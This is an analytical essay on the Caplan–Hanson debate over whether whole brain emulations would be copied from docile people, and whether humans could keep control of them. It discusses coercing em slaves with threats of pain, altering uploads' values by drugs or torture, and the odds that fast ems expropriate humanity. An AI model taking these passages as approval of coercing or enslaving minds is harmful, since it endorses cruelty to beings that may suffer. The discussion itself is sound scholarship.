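# Docility of whole brain emulations and the trade-offs in selecting them from scans

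## Brain emulations, scans and what docility means

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of one person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls this an "em". Nobody has made one. The idea interests economists and philosophers mainly because software is so easy to copy. A company could use a scan, which is a recording of one brain, to start a million workers with the same memories, skills and temperament. A handful of scans might then supply most of the labour in an economy, and whoever chose them would determine the character of the workforce.

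Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, expects that the people chosen for scanning will be very docile, but Hanson disagrees. They argued about this in 2016, when Hanson published a book on brain emulations. Their disagreement is related to older worries about what competition does to human values and whether anyone should create minds that want to serve.

### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic method, which is to record the structure of one brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. This requires an enormous database of parts and connections, plus the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next, but it doesn't require anyone to understand how a brain produces thought. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares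 this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without following the program's logic so long as she knows the language it is in. This matters for docility because people who can run a mind without understanding it are poorly placed to redesign it.

An emulation differs from a good imitation because it produces the right behaviour by running the same internal causes as the original brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation would either have the memory or lack it and say so. An employer who copies a calm accountant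 wants the copy to stay calm in situations that nobody has tested, and only an emulation offers a reason to expect that.

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three stages. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. They then map the wiring down to individual synapses, where one neuron meets another. Finally, they build a computer model from that wiring and tune it until the model neurons fire as the recorded ones did. They test the model against recordings they held back and in a simulated body.

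The mapping stage destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, take the brain out, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, but it too works on dead, fixed tissue. The methods that leave a person unharmed, such as fMRI and EEG, cannot make out single neurons. So Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumes that the first scans will be destructive and that the people scanned will be at the peak of their careers, with younger and more teachable people following later. (That a scan kills its subject is also why Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on his blog, stresses what the first volunteers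 would expect for their copies.)

### Where the work stands

The fruit fly is the most complex animal whose brain has been fully mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues list fully proofread wiring diagrams of a female fly's brain and a male's whole central nervous system. Models built on the fly's wiring have predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the mouse brain. The largest from a human also covers about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A whole human brain at comparable resolution would take more than two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

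Several announcements in 2026 sounded like more than this. In March the startup Eon Systems said that it had connected an emulation of a complete fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body, and that it planned to emulate a mouse within two years. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from a paper published in 2024, and Eon had not released its new work linking the model to the body. By September hobbyists had connected the male fly's map to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly, and concluded that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

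Realistic behaviour in such demonstrations is weak evidence that a model has copied what goes on inside the animal. The best warning is a deliberately absurd experiment in *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026). Tuthill and three co-authors connected the wiring of a nematode worm to the body of a virtual fly, and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The model walked very much like a real fly, but they learned nothing about either animal from it.

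The Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre with a researcher among the report's contributors, says human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli and colleagues say that current models still mostly leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits respond. Temperament plausibly depends a good deal on that chemistry, but they set aside the question of whether an emulation would preserve personality. Caplan and Hanson both assume that a scan of a meek person yields a meek em. That is a reasonable assumption about a successful emulation, but no experiment has come near testing it.

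### One good scan

Suppose a country needs a million bookkeepers, and one bookkeeper in ten thousand is both excellent at the job and willing to carry out any instruction without complaint. In an ordinary labour market, these people fill only a hundred of the jobs. The other 999,900 go to adequate workers who ask for time off and sometimes tell the manager he is wrong, so employers have to offer conditions these workers will accept. In an em market, employers can fill all million jobs with copies made from a single scan of one of the hundred. The rarity of such people then no longer matters, provided somebody can find one and scan them.

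Copying also justifies spending more to find the right person. A two-million-dollar search would be too expensive for filling one job, but it costs only two dollars per job if copies of that person fill a million. The same applies to training. Hanson told Gizmodo that one could train a single em to be a good lawyer and then make a billion copies, all good lawyers.

In 1994, Hanson worked through the example of a contract lawyer who is already an em. Somebody offers her a loan for the hardware to run a second copy of her. She has no strong feelings about having copies around, so she agrees if the copy's wages, after repaying the loan, would leave it a life worth living. The same reasoning leads her to make more copies until the growing supply of lawyers has pushed the wage down to the lowest she will accept. Lawyers who want more than that leave the trade, and copies of whoever will accept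 the lowest wage end up as a large fraction of the profession.

The lawyer in that story decides for herself whether to be copied, with no employer picking her, but competition still selects for a character trait, the willingness to live on little. Caplan (2016) argues instead that humans will at first control which brains they copy and the circumstances in which the copies wake up. Both arrangements produce a huge number of copies of a few people. Who those people are may well depend on who chooses them, and a lawyer who can refuse to be copied is harder to select for meekness than one who can't.

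In his book, Hanson estimates that most wages would go to the thousand most productive clans, each made up of all the ems descended from one original person. According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he imagines clans of billions or even trillions. "One scan per job" is therefore a simplification. Hanson also noted in 1994 that copies of one person think alike, which could handicap them in trades where creativity matters. He thought the sameness might help in contract law, though, since a client who has dealt with one copy knows what to expect from the next.

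### What counts as docile

In this dispute, docility means a lasting readiness to accept and carry out other people's directions without resistance, even at a cost to oneself. The word "lasting" excludes someone who obeys only because he is being held at gunpoint, since he would stop obeying once the threat was gone.

Docility needs a careful definition because Caplan's original question combines several traits. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* quotes him asking why ems would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who are content to serve their employers without complaint. Many people have some of those traits but not others.

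Imagine a hospital pharmacist called Ines who works seventy hours a week because she loves the work. She is kind, devoted to the hospital that trained her, and able to pick up a new procedure the first time someone shows it to her. But she is not docile. When the chief physician orders her one night to release a dose she believes is dangerous, she refuses, and when he insists, she wakes the hospital's director.

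Ines's long hours don't show whether she is docile. Hanson expects ems to be workaholics who work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it, but he denies that they would be especially docile. These views are consistent, because people can work long hours out of pride or ambition as well as obedience. Her kindness doesn't show that she is docile either. Agreeableness, one of the five traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality, includes both compliance and concern for others, and Ines refuses the order out of concern for the patient.

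Ines's loyalty is a different trait again, because loyalty is to someone or something in particular. She goes over the physician's head for the hospital's sake. A purely docile pharmacist would obey anyone who took the physician's place, even a thief. In 1994 Hanson worried about pirates who steal one copy of an em and set millions to work in hidden places. A docile scan with no particular attachments would suit such a pirate, so an owner has some reason to prefer loyalty.

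Slavery, finally, describes what other people may do to a worker, whatever the worker is like. If a company seized Ines's scan, paid her copies nothing and forbade them to leave, the copies would be slaves even if they went on refusing dangerous doses. A docile person can hold an ordinary contract and be free to quit. Caplan also distinguishes slavery from docility. He thinks self-interested creators will choose slavery, and that choosing docile personalities makes it more attractive to them.

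There remains a technical sense of the word. In 1990 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used "docile" in its dictionary meaning, "disposed to be taught". Simon, in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism*, wanted to explain how self-sacrifice could survive natural selection. Docile people absorb skills and manners from those around them without checking each item, and the skills are worth *d* extra children on average. Society takes advantage by also teaching them some behaviour that helps others and costs them *c* children. If *X* is the number of children a person would otherwise have, *p* the share of docile altruists in the population, and *b(c)* the number of children that each altruist's sacrifice adds for the population at large, then the docile and the selfish do as follows:

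$$F_{docile} = X + d - c + b(c)\,p \qquad\qquad F_{selfish} = X + b(c)\,p$$

Docile people average *d* − *c* more children than selfish ones. With *d* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.2, the difference is 0.3 children, and the docile share of the population grows. Docile people cannot keep the skills and drop the sacrifices, because nobody has the time or knowledge to work out which lessons benefit them and which benefit everyone else. Simon thought this helped to explain why employees adopt a firm's goals with more devotion than their pay accounts for.

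Ines, who learns at the first showing, is docile in Simon's sense. The two senses overlap, though. Simon counts a propensity to accept commands as part of docility, and someone who habitually accepts things without examining them may well accept orders as well as lessons. An employer looking for quick learners could also get some obedience.

In his model, a society that demands so much of its docile members that *c* exceeds *d* ends up with fewer of them. Ems might lose this safeguard. If an owner does the copying, the number of copies depends on the owner's profit, and a sacrifice that is bad for the em can increase that profit.

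### Choosing, altering, training

Suppose the hospital wants a pharmacist who will release the dose. It can copy someone other than Ines, alter Ines, or teach her to comply. Hanson treats these as separate methods. In his summary of what he and Caplan agree on, competition in an em economy drives a search for the most productive combination of people to scan, "mental tweaks" to make after scanning, training methods, and ways of organising work.

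Selection means choosing whom to copy, so it is limited to people who exist. If nobody alive combines Ines's skill with perfect obedience, selection can't provide that combination. The copies will also have whatever other traits accompany obedience in real people. Caplan's remark that ems would be "bred for docility" like farm animals is a little misleading, because breeders can push a trait further with every generation, whereas selection from a fixed set of scans can go no further than the most docile person in the set.

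A tweak could in principle go further without affecting the skill, but someone would have to know what to change, and emulation as Sandberg and Bostrom describe it does not provide that knowledge. Hanson assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks, though he imagines a thousand useful ones.

Training changes an em the way experience changes anyone, but copying lets an employer try many times and keep the best result. Hanson expects employers to want little variation among workers and a lot among trainees. This makes sense if an employer can put a hundred copies of Ines through a hundred different apprenticeships, select again among these versions of her, and copy whichever one turns out best.

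The distinction matters because research on existing workers can provide some evidence about selection, rather less about training that an employer can repeat at will, and almost none about tweaks that nobody has yet made.

Caplan and Hanson disagree first about whether docile scans would win out if employers were free to choose. That depends heavily on the disadvantages of docility. For example, a pharmacist who releases any dose on request serves an employer badly when the chief physician is wrong. If docile scans did win out, employers, the rest of humanity and the ems themselves might each have a different view of whether the result was good.

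## Caplan: employers would copy docile people, and humanity should be glad

Caplan first objected to Hanson's method. In his book, Hanson mostly argues by analogy that ems, as copies of people, will tend to do what people do in the same situation. But Hanson also expects employers to scan only a tiny, hand-picked group, and Caplan thought typical people were a poor guide to such an untypical workforce. So in a June 2016 post on Econlib, the economics website where he blogged, he asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy humble workaholics.

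In a short assessment for Econlib (2016), Caplan called it silly to talk about the love lives and religiosity of ems, since humans would pick robot-like people to copy. Soon afterwards, again on Econlib (2016), he wrote that Hanson's whole analysis "hinges on which people get emulated" and that no standard academic theory answers that question. He reckoned that if employers copied the most robot-like people and enslaved them, at least 90 per cent of the details in Hanson's book were wrong, though he lowered the figure to 80 after checking five random pages.

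Caplan uses "robot-like" to mean more than docile. In *Hanson's Predictions*, his notes on those five pages, he describes ems who are bothered by doing a bad job for their human creators and by little else. They identify with their owner's interests, belong to the owner's team rather than to a clan of their own copies, and never make excuses. A docile person need not be like this. A clerk who never questions an order may still grieve for her mother and go to church on Sundays, and an em made from her scan would still grieve and want to go to church. Employers who can only choose among existing people would probably find obedient people much more easily than people who care about almost nothing but their work.

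### The five steps

By July Hanson was complaining that Caplan wouldn't explain his reasoning. Caplan thought he had explained it repeatedly, but he set it out again:

1. Most humans won't see ems as human, so the law won't either.
2. Humans will at first control which brains they copy and what the copies wake up to. Without moral or legal barriers they will follow their self-interest, and slavery will be one of their options.
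3. The only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that owners don't know how much each one can do. Choosing docile people strengthens the case for slavery.
4. Copying gives owners that knowledge, because they can test a few dozen copies and learn what all the others are capable of.
5. Humans will keep their control as the em economy grows. Treating ems more kindly will cost more and more, and docile ems are unlikely to organise a rebellion.

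He also corrected Hanson, who had attributed to him the view that all ems would be "fully slaves with no human personality". Caplan's own claim was that "a large majority" would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". (Hanson's version wasn't baseless. In his notes on the five pages Caplan had written, "Humans own ems, ems own nothing.")

The milder wording makes the forecast easier to believe, because it allows for some spirited ems in jobs that need them. It also weakens Caplan's later argument that docile ems would keep humanity safe. If there were a trillion ems and 2 per cent of them had ordinary human temperaments, twenty billion ems would be of the kind he considers dangerous.

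### Would people care about ems?

Caplan believes that sympathy has a huge influence on how societies turn out. On Econlib (2016), he wrote that the United States wouldn't enslave Canada even if doing so were profitable, and that few Americans would even consider it. He also thinks that modern slaves would earn their owners far more than free workers earn their employers, because free workers can threaten to quit and so claim a larger share of what they produce. If he is right, slavery would often be profitable and sympathy does much to prevent it, so it matters a great deal whether anyone would sympathize with ems.

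Caplan expects that hardly anyone would empathize with ems. He argues that human empathy exists mainly to encourage cooperation between humans and extends only slightly to other animals, chiefly the larger mammals. He thinks people would treat ems worse than mammals and more like characters in a video game. His evidence is *The Twilight Zone*, in which people's attitudes change at once when they discover that something that looks human is a machine inside. One reader objected that fiction is very weak evidence, and offered a story of his own in which somebody feels terrible guilt after hurting a small robot that shrieks and bleeds.

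Survey results on almost exactly this question go against Caplan's comparison. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) report on surveys from 2021 and 2023 in which Americans rated their moral concern for eleven kinds of AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Exact digital copies of human brains were rated highest, at 3.43, and video game characters lowest, at 2.46.

That doesn't refute him, since people can express concern in a survey without giving anything up, and 3.43 is only a little above the middle of the scale. Only 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. His analogy with mammals is also stronger than the one with video games, because people who feel something for cattle still eat them. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) describes a national sample from late 2024 in which 90 per cent reported a meat-eating diet. In that sample, 35 per cent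 thought sentient AI was possible, 25 per cent thought it was not, and the rest weren't sure.

But 66 per cent of them wanted to ban the development of sentient AI. This suggests that the public might forbid anyone to make ems, rather than free or enslave them, an outcome that Caplan's five steps leave out. A company selling ems could get round a ban on sentient AI by arguing, as Caplan does, that ems aren't sentient.

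Docility may affect how much sympathy ems get. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, showed 1,163 people descriptions of AIs that differed in eleven features, and asked how wrong it would be to harm each one. The features that mattered most were a human-like physical body and prosociality, which includes cooperating and expressing emotion. Hanson guesses on Overcoming Bias that perhaps 20 per cent of ems would do physical tasks, so most would lack such a body. But a friendly, cooperative em would score well on prosociality, so the people Caplan expects employers to choose might attract more sympathy than he allows for. An employer who foresaw this could look for docile people who show little emotion.

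### What the owner knows

Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, doubts that sympathy and the law could both fail to protect the copies at the start, since nobody would volunteer for a fatal scan without expecting decent treatment for them. If both did fail, Caplan thinks an owner who feels nothing for his workers would still have one reason to go easy on them, which is that he doesn't know what they can do.

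Suppose an owner has ten slaves who process forms. The slowest can process 50 a day, the next 60, and so on up to 140, but the owner doesn't know how many each can do. If he demands 140 from everyone, he punishes nine people who may have done their best, but if he demands only 50, the fastest can stop little more than a third of the way through the day. In his reply to Hanson, Caplan gives the example of an owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output, and who would have to kill 90 per cent of them to carry out the threat.

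Owners in this position do better if they add some rewards. Caplan thinks this is why slave owners sometimes offered better treatment or cash, and why some slaves could buy their freedom. He gives the same explanation for the milder treatment of artisan and city slaves. He attributes the milder treatment of domestic slaves to sympathy, since their owners saw them every day.

Now suppose that all ten workers are copies of the one who can process 140 forms. The owner can demand 140 from everyone and punish only those who slack. To find the right number, Caplan says, the owner can create a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel and see what they accomplish. The owner then tells all the other copies to match that output or suffer "horrible pain".

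This would work for forms, but many jobs are harder to check. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, thought it plausible only for fairly uniform tasks that stay uniform over long periods of subjective time. Ems could run much faster than humans, so an owner who checked in once a day would see an ordinary em worker about once every three or four years of the em's life. McCluskey compared this to the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago, and noted that slavery hasn't usually worked well in such conditions. An owner may know that a worker can process 140 forms in a day, but have no idea whether she tried her hardest on a design that took her three years.

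The owner could put fast ems in charge of other fast ems. McCluskey expects em managers to sympathize with their workers much as human managers do. But Caplan observed in Econlib that owners chose the overseers of field slaves for their lack of sympathy. An em owner could choose managers' scans for the same trait.

### Why docility pays

Caplan expects ems to be docile because docile ems are cheaper to own. They will do what they can without their owners spending resources on torturing and scaring them into compliance. Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers", whose job was to make them docile. An owner who starts from the scan of a docile person can skip the breaking. Science fiction writers imagine genetic engineers producing model slaves, and Caplan calls emulation a quicker way to get the same result.

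One can write his comparison down. Let *v* be the value of a defiant slave's work, *h* the cost of the hardware she runs on, and *k* the cost of coercing her. A docile slave needs no coercion, but her work is worth less by some amount *l*, perhaps because she doesn't point out her owner's mistakes. The owner prefers the docile slave when

$$v - l - h > v - h - k, \quad \text{that is, when } l < k.$$

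Caplan can be right about this choice even if docile workers aren't the best workers. The owner will prefer them as long as their docility loses him less than he would otherwise spend on coercion. If coercion would cost him 10 (*k*) and docility loses him 5 (*l*), he chooses docility, but not if an uncorrected mistake costs him 50.

It also follows that docility and terror are substitutes, so an owner who has chosen docile scans would have little use for horrible pain, although Caplan's five steps include both. The inequality compares only two kinds of slave. A free and ambitious em who will work for slightly more than the cost of her hardware might be worth more to an employer than either, and Hanson thinks the most productive ems would be more like her.

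Caplan gives two reasons for expecting human control to last, and I find one of them weak even on his own assumptions. Treating ems more kindly costs more in total when there are more of them, but their owners' income also grows with the number of ems, so kinder treatment needn't take a larger share of that income.

The stronger reason is the ems' docility. Caplan says that, like farm animals, they would give their owners little cause to fear an organised revolt. He thinks humans can stay in charge without following what the ems do, just as a chief executive can run a firm without knowing every detail.

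McCluskey's point about speed is a problem here too. He estimated that top em managers would do something like millennia of work between visits from the owner, and that a company that waited for its owner would lose to one whose managers used their own judgement. Unlike farm animals, these managers would have to run the business. They may be perfectly docile, but an owner who gives them no directions for a thousand years isn't controlling much of what they do.

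### Half a per cent per generation

Caplan also considers what would happen if ems were psychologically like ordinary people rather than docile. Hanson hopes that humans could then retire comfortably on their investments, since ems would rely on the same laws and financial systems and so be reluctant to seize human property. In his first critique on Econlib, Caplan replied that ems would live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40 per cent.

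He doesn't show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Humanity gets through one generation with probability 0.995, and through *n* generations with probability 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times. The figure reaches 40 per cent at 102 generations:

$$1 - 0.995^{102} \approx 0.40$$

At 25 years each, 102 generations take about 2,550 years of em time. If ems ran only a thousand times faster than humans, a human year would contain 40 generations, and the risk would be 18 per cent.

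Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees, and that he could say little about what might follow the year or two he expects the era to last. Caplan wasn't satisfied, and told Hanson that by his argument humans were likely to be wiped out one year into the em era. That slightly overstates his figure, under which the risk doesn't pass 50 per cent until the 139th generation and is 64 per cent over two human years.

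The 0.5 per cent is an illustration, and Caplan offers no evidence for it. His calculation also treats the risk as constant, and each generation as a fresh and independent draw. Other assumptions start from the same 0.5 per cent and end up far apart:

| Assumption about the risk | Chance of expropriation within 102 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.5% in every generation | 40% |
| Rises steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% | 64% |
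| Starts at 0.5% and shrinks by a twentieth each generation | 9% |
| One chance in ten that it is 5% in every generation, otherwise zero | 10% |

Caplan expects the risk to rise. In his assessment for Econlib, he argues that ems would develop a separate identity and social network within a few em generations, and that this would make conflict, perhaps genocidal conflict, more likely. The risk might instead shrink if each generation that respected human property made it more natural for the next to do the same.

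In the last row of the table, nobody knows beforehand whether ems are the sort of people who would turn on humanity. The average risk in the first generation is still 0.5 per cent, but if the ems turn out to be harmless, they stay harmless, and more generations add no danger. This may be closer to the truth for ems than for ordinary people, because later generations could consist largely of new copies of the same few originals. But those copies would grow up in different circumstances, so treating the whole series as a single draw would go too far.

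None of this makes human-like ems look safe. A 10 per cent chance of losing everything within a year would be appalling, and Caplan's point would hold even if the probability were below 40 per cent.

### The future Caplan hopes for

At the end of his first critique, Caplan wrote that if employers choose docile people to copy, the resulting ems would "pose no serious threat to mankind even in the long-run". Humans would stay in charge of politics and business, and Hanson's picture of a peaceful retirement for them would be "basically right". Caplan sees no reason to pity humans for having no work to do, just as nobody pities the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars.

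So he hopes the em era comes, though he calls it "astronomically unlikely". (Elsewhere he allows a 1 per cent chance of ems within a century, which is low but hardly astronomical.)

The risk also accumulates over generations of docile ems. With 102 generations in a human year, docility would have to cut the risk per generation from one in 200 to about one in 10,000 to bring the yearly risk down to 1 per cent. Even then, the risk would add up to about 63 per cent over a human century. Caplan's "even in the long-run" therefore holds only if docility is extraordinarily reliable or the risk doesn't keep recurring.

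### Would ems feel anything?

Caplan likes this future partly because it would make humans safe and wealthy, and partly because he believes ems wouldn't be conscious, so enslaving them would hurt nobody. He wrote in July that ems would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder". He calls the scenario a great outcome for people who share that belief. If ems are conscious, he says, their lives would be "hard, if not hellish" even in Hanson's version, which is gentler than his own.

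Caplan has long held views of this kind. In *Solving the Mind-Body Problem*, written as a student in 1992, he defended dualism, the view that the mind is more than matter, and denied that mental states are functions or computer programs. *Is It Really Conscious?* gives his fuller argument about machines. It starts from the fact that people observe only their own thoughts and feelings and have to infer everyone else's. Outward signs are an unreliable basis for that inference. *War and Peace* expresses more complex thoughts than the typical human does, yet nobody believes the book is conscious, while almost everybody believes a mouse is. Responding to a user is also unreliable evidence, since nobody who raises a chess program's difficulty level wonders whether it has begun to feel. On this argument, a machine might act exactly as if it had feelings and have none.

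This is a good argument against trusting behaviour alone. It is weaker against ems, which would share the internal causes of a person's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. To rule out feeling in ems, Caplan needs to explain why those causes aren't enough to produce it.

In *A Philosophical Bet*, an earlier exchange with Hanson, Caplan argues that taking neurology seriously would at most teach us that thoughts and feelings require a biological brain. Someone could put out a fire by pouring a real brain over it, he says, but nobody would infer that a program simulating a brain could do the same. A simulated brain indeed couldn't, but a simulated calculator really does add, and Caplan's example doesn't settle whether pain is more like putting out a fire or more like adding. In *Beware Concept Intuitions*, Hanson traces the disagreement to Caplan's intuition that nothing could be both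 mind and matter. He replies that people once drew conclusions that now seem quaint from an equally firm distinction between the living and the dead.

Caplan and Hanson disagree about how much the survival of biological humans matters. Caplan asked Hanson to rate some possible futures and reported the answers on Econlib (2016). On a scale from 0 to 10, Hanson gave a 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally, and a 5 to one that reaches the em era. If biological humans went extinct a year after that, he would lower the 5 only to 4.9. Caplan was appalled. He wrote that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. Hanson replied that a drop from 5 to 4.9 is an enormous harm if the whole future is worth an enormous amount.

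Caplan's approval depends on ems not being conscious, but his forecast about employers doesn't, because an owner can profit from a docile em whether or not it feels anything. Someone who accepts all five steps but thinks that ems can suffer would expect rich, safe humans and a vast population of slaves, some of them working under threat of torture. Caplan concedes that he may be wrong about machine consciousness. With a trillion ems, even a 1 per cent chance that he is wrong means an expected ten billion suffering slaves, if conscious ems' lives would be as bad as he thinks.

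## Hanson: the most productive ems would not be especially docile

Hanson and Caplan agree that competing employers would look for the most productive people to copy. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson measures productivity per subjective minute, meaning a minute as the em experiences it. Each subjective minute takes about the same amount of computing whether the em runs at a thousand times human speed or at half of it, so an em who gets more done per subjective minute produces more for the same spending on computing.

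In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson argues that the best guide to what the most productive ems would be like is the few hundred most productive people in the world today. He says threats of pain do not drive these people, and that employers who want someone to be creative, think carefully or persuade others mostly rely on other motives. He later added on Overcoming Bias that the most productive people he knew were nothing like Caplan's robot-like workers, and he challenged Caplan to name any workers or groups who were. He had used dozens of articles on what correlates with high productivity for his book, and he never came across one claiming that robot-like people do best in modern jobs.

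Caplan replied to Hanson that this research covers workers who are free to quit. He thinks terror motivates workers who can't leave, even in complex work, and he pointed to the scientists who built Stalin's nuclear weapons. That example may show that fear works, but it is a poor example of docility, because Stalin wouldn't have needed to frighten docile physicists.

Hanson's evidence can also overlook docile people who are highly productive, because people usually become known for their productivity by competing for good posts, arguing for their ideas and turning down work that doesn't suit them. A gifted engineer who does whatever her manager asks may spend thirty years on his projects while he gets the credit, and nobody would list her among the most productive people in the world. An employer who tested candidates for scanning could find her even if she had no ambition. Since the employer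 needs only one scan, he would care how far she fell short of the best engineer of any temperament, not whether she was typical of talented engineers.

### Output and profit

But an employer might choose a less productive worker if he can keep more of what she produces. When Hanson tried to restate Caplan's position, he guessed that people might have an urge to dominate creatures they don't respect. Caplan answered in *Robin's Turing Test* that his reason was simply profit.

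One can work out how much less. Suppose a free em produces goods worth *y*<sub>F</sub> a day and earns a wage *w*, out of which she pays for her own hardware. A docile slave produces *y*<sub>D</sub> and costs her owner only the hardware, *h*. The free em is the better choice when

$$y_F - w > y_D - h, \quad \text{that is, when } y_F - y_D > w - h.$$

The right-hand side is what the free em has left after paying for her hardware. When ems are new and scarce, a good lawyer might earn 500 a day on hardware that costs 100, so she would have to produce over 400 more than the slave to be worth hiring. Hanson expects copying to push wages down almost to the cost of staying alive. If she then earns 101, she has to produce only just over 1 more than the slave.

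A reader made a similar point about guards in a comment on Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, a post from the same summer. If ems earn 0.1 per cent more than subsistence, an owner who spends 0.1 per cent of an em's running costs on guarding it gains nothing by enslaving it. A docile slave might not need guarding, but the owner would still gain only 0.1 per cent.

Once wages have fallen, small differences in output determine which ems employers choose. This supports Hanson if ambitious people produce more than docile ones, but it would support Caplan just as much if docile people produced more, because employers would then prefer them even as free workers. The temptation to enslave ems is greatest at the beginning, while wages are high.

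### What Hanson concedes

Hanson allows that ems might be "somewhat more submissive and workaholic" than today's workers, and he thinks people have already changed a good deal in both respects. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Workers in rich countries also accept far more open ranking and dominance at work than most foragers or farmers would have tolerated.

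Hanson makes these comparisons to defend his method. Scholars use what they know about people today to understand people who worked those hours, so they can do the same for ems who are rather more submissive than we are. This is a good reply to Caplan's complaint that typical people are a poor guide to ems, but it is weaker evidence that ems would be only *somewhat* more submissive. People came to accept much more ranking as foragers became farmers and farmers became factory workers, without anyone choosing which of them to copy. An employer who can pick one person out of millions could presumably go further. Hanson thinks extreme submission is implausible, as he also told the blogger Scott Alexander, but the history of working hours doesn't rule it out.

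### The people investors would look for

In 1994 Hanson made a forecast closer to Caplan's. He wrote that investors choosing whom to upload would probably look for "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", because these people had the best chance of repaying their loans. By extreme values he meant a willingness to work for very low wages and to value life even when it is hard. He also thought someone could change an upload's values with drugs or even torture, restarting from the same copy each time an experiment failed. He didn't advocate such experiments, and suspected that ordinary people were varied and flexible enough to make them unnecessary.

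People with pliable values might well be docile, but the investors in Hanson's 1994 paper are lenders, and an upload who borrows from them keeps whatever she earns beyond her repayments. Over many rounds of copying, Hanson expected selection to favour uploads who earned the greatest long-term return for their own line of copies. Such an upload works very hard, but for her clan. Hanson suggested that readers who hoped to be among the few highly copied people ask themselves how much they would value a hard and alien life, whether they could learn new skills quickly, and whether they could get along with people like themselves, but he didn't suggest asking whether they took orders well.

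In the 2016 book, the first people scanned are high earners, and their copies remain recognizably human. The passages that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions* describe ems who may have billions of "super-twins" to ask for help and may feel like expatriates among other clans. When upsetting things happen to them, they take comfort in knowing that their clan planned for most of these events. Hanson suggests that ems, who never fall physically ill, may come to plead temporary mental illness when they want to get out of social obligations, an excuse that a perfectly docile em wouldn't need.

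These ems do conform, but mainly to their clans. Hanson thinks a clan may discourage open disagreement so that its members keep thinking of themselves as the same person. An employer would welcome this conformity only while the clan shared his goals. If a clan of ten million accountants decided that his instructions were dishonest, all of them might refuse to follow them.

### Volunteers for a fatal scan

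Hanson also argues from the fact that the first scans would be fatal, though this argument concerns slavery more than temperament. He expects the first volunteers to be high earners in a world that forbids slavery. They wouldn't expect their copies to become slaves, and their society would try to prevent it. He told Caplan on Overcoming Bias that either the first people scanned see ems as human and expect them to be treated decently, or somebody kills those people against their will.

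High earners can demand good terms, because they already have good lives and must give them up to be scanned. Caplan comes closest to answering this with his second step, that humans will at first control the copying. But that step is about the people who do the copying, and he doesn't explain why the person about to die would agree to their terms.

But some people fit neither of Hanson's possibilities. A dying man who believes, as Caplan does, that ems feel nothing might sell his scan to provide for his children, and he would have no reason to bargain over how his copies are treated. In 1994 Hanson suggested that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains a company has frozen after death in the hope of reviving them. Researchers would need legal permission to dissect and experiment on their brains. Some of these patients might have agreed to this in advance,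 but none could negotiate when they were scanned.

Children are an even harder case. In Hanson's account, destructive scans of "the most promising young children" follow soon after those of the high earners. A young child can't meaningfully agree to a fatal scan, so a parent or someone else would have to decide. She would also have no career to show what sort of worker she was, and whoever raised her copies could try to make them obedient.

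Some adults would agree knowing exactly what awaited their copies. Matt Cederholm, a commenter on Caplan's July post, asked why nobody would copy people who enjoy servitude, since such people surely exist. Their consent could be genuine. So even if the need for volunteers kept slavery out of the early em economy, it wouldn't keep docile people out. An employer might find it easier to reach an agreement with them than with anyone else.

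### Whether consent binds a later buyer

Suppose that Ines, the pharmacist who refuses dangerous orders, volunteers to be scanned under a contract with the hospital that gives every copy of her a wage and the right to resign. Twenty years later the hospital goes bankrupt, and a liquidator sells her scan to a company abroad. A court might still hold the company to the contract. The company might also honor it to encourage other people to volunteer. And the copies might refuse to work without pay, since each of them remembers what she signed.

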